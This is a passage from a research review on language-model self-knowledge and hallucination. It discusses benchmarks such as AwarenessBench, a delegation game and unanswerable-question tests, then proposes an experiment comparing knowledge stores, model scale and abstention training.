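### Why ordinary benchmarks can't separate the views

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 released models on 15 abilities and found that larger and more advanced models tended to score higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, and small or early models such as Claude 3 Haiku generally did worse. Scale may explain this pattern, but the models also differ in age, training text and post-training, and commercial developers rarely publish enough about any of these to separate their effects.

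One of the 15 abilities is close to coverage awareness. The model answers a hard question, then says whether it thinks it knows how to solve it. Its score is

(right answers it claimed to know + wrong answers it said it didn't know) / all answers.

A model that answers 10% of the questions correctly and marks every question as unknown is 90% accurate at judging what it knows. It scores higher than a model that answers half of them correctly and judges itself with 80% accuracy, even though its judgments don't distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't.

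Hallucination rates can mislead in the other direction, because when a model has learned more facts, its remaining gaps may be harder. This is worse when the training text is unknown, because testers usually can't tell whether a wrong answer means the fact was missing from that text or the model failed to recall it.

The wording of a question can also help predict whether a model will answer it correctly. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained a program to make this prediction for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. Its only input was the question, encoded by a separate network with 22.7 million weights rather than by Llama. On six datasets it scored between 0.67 and 0.83, where guessing scores 0.5. It could exploit the fact that Llama was much better at some subjects than others, and that guessing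 gets a yes-or-no question right half the time.

A predictor that used Llama's internal activity scored 0.89 on one of these datasets, only 0.06 more than the program given only the question. When the test questions came from subject areas absent from the predictors' training, the scores fell to 0.70 and 0.58, respectively. Llama's activity therefore carries information about what Llama knows, but much less than one would infer from the 0.89 score. Other probes may also succeed partly because of the same cues.

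### Reading confidence from choices

Some experiments let an animal skip a trial when it is unsure, so researchers can study its confidence without relying on self-reports. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this idea into a delegation game for language models. Ackerman (2026) describes the game in slides for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The model and a simulated teammate first answer 50 questions, and the model learns which of the teammate's answers were right. For each new question, the model either answers or passes it to the teammate, aiming to get as many right answers as possible between them.

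Suppose the model can answer 50 of 100 questions and the teammate has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. If the model correctly identifies those 50, it keeps them and delegates the rest, and the team averages 50 + 30 = 80 correct answers. If it delegates half the questions at random, the team averages 55, fewer than the 60 the teammate would average alone.

Ackerman compared each choice to answer or delegate with whether the model had answered the same question correctly in an earlier test. The analysis controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length. For some models, it also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many of the 17 models still tended to answer what they knew and delegate what they didn't, but the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3, where 1 is perfect. The models' choices correlated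 more strongly with their earlier uncertainty over the answer options, at nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better on both measures.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat its better member working alone, by 5.4 percentage points on a science test and 8.6 on obscure facts. Many models relied at least as much on how hard a question looked, and they were often wrong to do so. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they had done better than average on them.

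Habits from post-training may also hide a good internal signal. OpenAI's models nearly always favoured answering for themselves, GPT-5 most strongly. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, and that the general pattern was the same when models could pass instead of delegating. So although the game doesn't rely on what models say about themselves, a poor result doesn't prove poor awareness. The game also compares released models, so it can't show whether size or post-training produced the improvement.

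### Questions whose answers are out of reach

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, addressed the problem of unknown training text by choosing questions that a model should be unable to answer. They wrote 750 questions of each of four kinds:

- questions about invented people, organisations, places, concepts and works
- questions about events after the model's training data ended
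- questions about true but very obscure facts
- questions about a value that the researchers had blacked out in a supplied document

They scored each model on three things. *E*₁ is the share of replies that declined or hedged, *E*₂ is 1 minus the share that stated something wrong without qualification, and *E*₃ is 1 minus the calibration error of the unqualified answers. The overall score is

0.30*E*₁ + 0.45*E*₂ + 0.25*E*₃.

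Claude 5 Sonnet scored highest of the 14 models, with 0.30 × 0.74 + 0.45 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.86 = 0.81. GPT-4o mini scored lowest, with 0.31. The models differed most on invented things, where scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.93.

The study's best feature is a control in which the researchers restored the missing value in 259 of the documents and asked the same questions again. The models declined to answer in 96.6% of cases when the value was missing, answered correctly in 99.2% when it was there, and did both in 95.8%. This shows that their caution about documents was not a habit of refusing. GPT-5.4 mini answered every restored question correctly but scored only 0.41 overall, so the low scores can't be explained by models being unable to report a stated fact.

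The other three kinds of question have no such control. A model that refused every question would get full marks on *E*₁ and *E*₂, although its overall score would be undefined because *E*₃ needs some answers. The obscure facts were also less obscure than intended, since models answered 23.6% of the questions about them correctly and without qualification.

Models that did well on documents with blacked-out values did not necessarily do well on invented things. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first on the documents and tenth on invented things, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked eleventh on the documents and first on invented things. Fourteen models are too few to establish that the two abilities are independent. But these results suggest that developers who add a document store should test whether the model notices what the documents lack, instead of inferring this from how it behaves without them.

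Grading was another weakness. A program sorted the replies, and on a sample of 560 it detected less caution than human coders did, understating *E*₁ by 0.14 on average. The four Claude models ranked highest under both gradings, so the broad ranking is more reliable than the exact scores.

### Experiments with known training text

Testers can know what a model has read if they build its training text themselves. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained only on text that other language models generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The largest, with 13 billion weights, declined to answer 20% of the time when asked about subjects from those articles and 67% of the time when asked about 600 subjects from other Wikipedia articles. OLMoE, a model trained on web text, declined only 7% of the time on the second group, but 81% of its checkable statements were right, probably because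 it had read about many of those subjects.

The model clearly declines more often outside its training text, with no store to consult. But a fifth of the training questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, and the researchers did not train a version without them, so the result can't show whether the ability would have appeared without those questions. The two groups of subjects also came from different lists instead of a random split.

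The models trained without names come closer to a decisive comparison, because Cohen and colleagues paired each with an ordinary model at five sizes. They tested both models before and after abstention training, in which they replaced a model's wrong answers with "I don't know the answer" and fine-tuned the model on the result. For a set of factual statements, the table gives the share of attempted answers that were right.

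| Weights | Ordinary | Without names | Ordinary, after abstention training | Without names, after abstention training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 35% | 53% | 50% | 70% |
| 360 million | 36% | 56% | 51% | 72% |
| 1 billion | 44% | 60% | 56% | 76% |
| 1.7 billion | 47% | 63% | 52% | 74% |
| 3 billion | 46% | 64% | 55% | 76% |

The gap was 16 to 19 points before abstention training and 19 to 23 points after it, and it did not steadily shrink as the models grew. This seems to suggest that neither scale nor abstention training can substitute for changing how a model handles facts. But the models without names recall almost nothing unaided, so their results depended on evidence supplied with the question. The ordinary models also gave fewer right answers overall, so the comparison was not at equal accuracy, and 3 billion weights is small by current standards.

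### A proposed experiment

The design that follows is this reference's own proposal. It combines the useful parts of these studies and tries to remove their main weaknesses.

Researchers would train models with 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 billion weights. At each size, they would build one system with a knowledge store, one with abstention training, one with both and one with neither, for a total of sixteen systems.

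All the systems would train on the same ordinary text, mixed with 10 million invented facts about invented people. The researchers would generate these people in pairs and toss a coin to decide which of the two enters the text, so that names and wording give no clue to what a model has read. To check that this worked, they would run a program that sees only the questions. It should score 0.5, the level of chance, at telling known from unknown.

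Each fact would appear between once and a thousand times, in several wordings. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier work in which models could answer questions about invented people only if the facts had appeared in several sentence templates during pretraining. Some names should closely resemble others, because a similarity search may return the wrong person's record.

The number of facts matters because the smallest model should run short of room and the largest should not. *It's All Training* cites an estimate that networks can store about 2 bits per weight, and a finding that this falls by a factor of 20 when seven-eighths of the text is junk. A fact with 1,000 equally likely answers takes about 10 bits. On the lower figure, the smallest model could hold

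0.3 billion × 2 / 20 / 10 = 3 million facts,

and the largest could hold 100 million. These are rough limits, and a pilot run should check them before anyone pays for the full experiment.

The systems with a store would use the limited memory models' method, which moves marked facts into a database during pretraining. The database would hold exactly the facts in the training text. Building and searching it costs money, so the systems without one would get extra training passes over the same text at equal cost.

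**Abstention training.** Half the systems would practise declining questions about facts missing from the text, and the other half would get the same amount of practice on answerable questions. The test would use different people and some kinds of fact that never appeared in this training. Otherwise it might measure practice on one task, as the diary experiment partly did.

### What to measure

The main measure should be how well a system separates known from unknown questions. Calibration alone is a poor guide, because a calibrated model may give every answer the same confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, instead measures

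I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness),

the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that the model's confidence removes. For Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, this was 0.30 for the base model and 0.26 for the instruction-tuned one on trivia, but 0.15 and 0.16 on Natural Questions. So even a measure designed to separate awareness from knowledge can favour different models on different questions.

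Statistical corrections for accuracy can also fail. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) notes that recent work has challenged the claim that a popular measure, the M-ratio, is independent of accuracy. Designing experiments so that accuracy is equal is safer.

The researchers would first find a set of facts that all sixteen systems get right when forced to answer. Each system would then decline to answer whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. For a plain model, confidence could be the probability of its answer, and for a system with a store, the similarity of the best matching record. The researchers would set each threshold so that the system correctly answers 80% of the known questions, then count how many unknown questions it also answers. Nearly all of those answers will be wrong. If a plain model answers 50% of the unknown questions and the system with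 a store answers 10%, the store's advantage is 40 percentage points. Every system would get the same questions, so that a larger model's extra knowledge doesn't change the test.

The unknown questions should include missing facts about familiar people, such as the birthplace of someone whose employer is in the text. These questions test whether a system knows its gaps or merely recognises names. The researchers should also report what each system does without a threshold, because that is what users would see.

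A second measure is the number of facts a system holds. If it correctly answers 40% of a random sample of the 10 million facts, it holds about 4 million. This shows whether a system declines the right questions because it can recognize gaps in its knowledge or because it holds very few facts.

The third set of tests would delete 2,000 facts and change another 2,000. Researchers would edit records in the store and use further training or knowledge editing on the weights, with the same budget for each system. The system should then decline to answer questions about deleted facts. For changed facts, it should give the new answer, reject the old one and correctly answer questions that depend on the new fact. Control questions about unrelated facts would test whether the edits damaged other knowledge. When Davidson and colleagues taught models invented facts, accuracy on such control questions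 stayed close to its starting level.

All these experiments need careful grading. Cacioli first reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence, then found that the grading program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. It often failed when the right answer was part of a longer sentence. After correction, the perfect inverse ranking between accuracy and informative confidence weakened on trivia and disappeared on Natural Questions. Using short answers from a fixed list would avoid most of these grading errors.

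### What each view predicts

The table shows how the store's advantage might look under each view. The figures are invented, and only their pattern matters.

| Store's advantage, in points | 0.3 billion weights | 1 billion | 3 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale is enough | 40 | 25 | 12 | 3 |
| Stores are needed, with or without abstention training | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Post-training matters, without abstention training | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
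| Post-training matters, with abstention training | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If scale is enough, the advantage of explicit stores should shrink towards zero as models grow, even without abstention training. If stores are needed, the advantage should persist at every size, and abstention training should do little to reduce it. If post-training is what matters, abstention training should remove most of the advantage even in the smallest models.

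The mixed view predicts that plain models will learn to decline to answer about as well as systems with a store, but that systems with a store will still handle deletions and changes better. Larger networks may not close that gap, because the larger networks that Davidson and colleagues trained retained old facts better, which could make deletion harder.

### How many questions and training runs it would take

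Suppose one system wrongly answers 50% of the unknown questions and another 45%. The number of questions needed for each system is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.50 − 0.45)² ≈ 1,560.

The 1.96 keeps the chance of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Detecting a 10-point difference, between 50% and 40%, would take only about 385 questions. Showing that the store's advantage is 5 points smaller at one size than at another takes about 3,100 questions per system, because the comparison involves four error rates instead of two. The millions of invented people can easily supply this many questions.

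Each design needs more than one training run, because two models trained in the same way from different random starting weights will give somewhat different results, and more questions can't remove that variation. Şenol and colleagues had too few pairs when they compared four newer models with their predecessors. All four had improved, but with four pairs the smallest possible *p*-value in their test was 2/2⁴ = 0.125, so the result could not be significant at 5%. Two runs of each design at each of the four sizes would give eight pairs and a minimum *p*-value of 2/2⁸, or about 0.008. That is enough to test whether stores help overall, but testing one size separately with the same test would take at least six pairs at that size.

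### Results that would leave the question open

The store's advantage might fall from 40 points to 20 and stop there, or it might still be falling at 10 billion weights. In either case, supporters of scale could reasonably say the models were too small, since leading models are far larger. A steady decline across four sizes would strengthen their case, but extending the trend to much larger models would still be a guess.

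The advantage could also appear to shrink because the test is too easy. If both systems, at the largest size, wrongly answer almost none of the questions they don't know the answers to, the gap between them has to be small. The researchers would then need harder questions, such as ones on missing facts about very familiar people.

Training models to decline questions they can't answer might work only for the kinds of fact the training covered. If models learned to decline when they didn't know someone's birthplace but still made up employers, the result would favour neither post-training nor explicit knowledge stores as a general solution.

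Even a lasting advantage for the store would not prove that a store is required, since a probe or a learned memory might perform as well. Researchers could add a probe to every plain model with little extra compute, and test a learned memory at one or two sizes. The proposed store is also complete by construction, whereas real ones such as Wikidata have large gaps. To find out how much of the advantage would remain in practice, they could delete half the records at random, without telling the system, and rerun the test.
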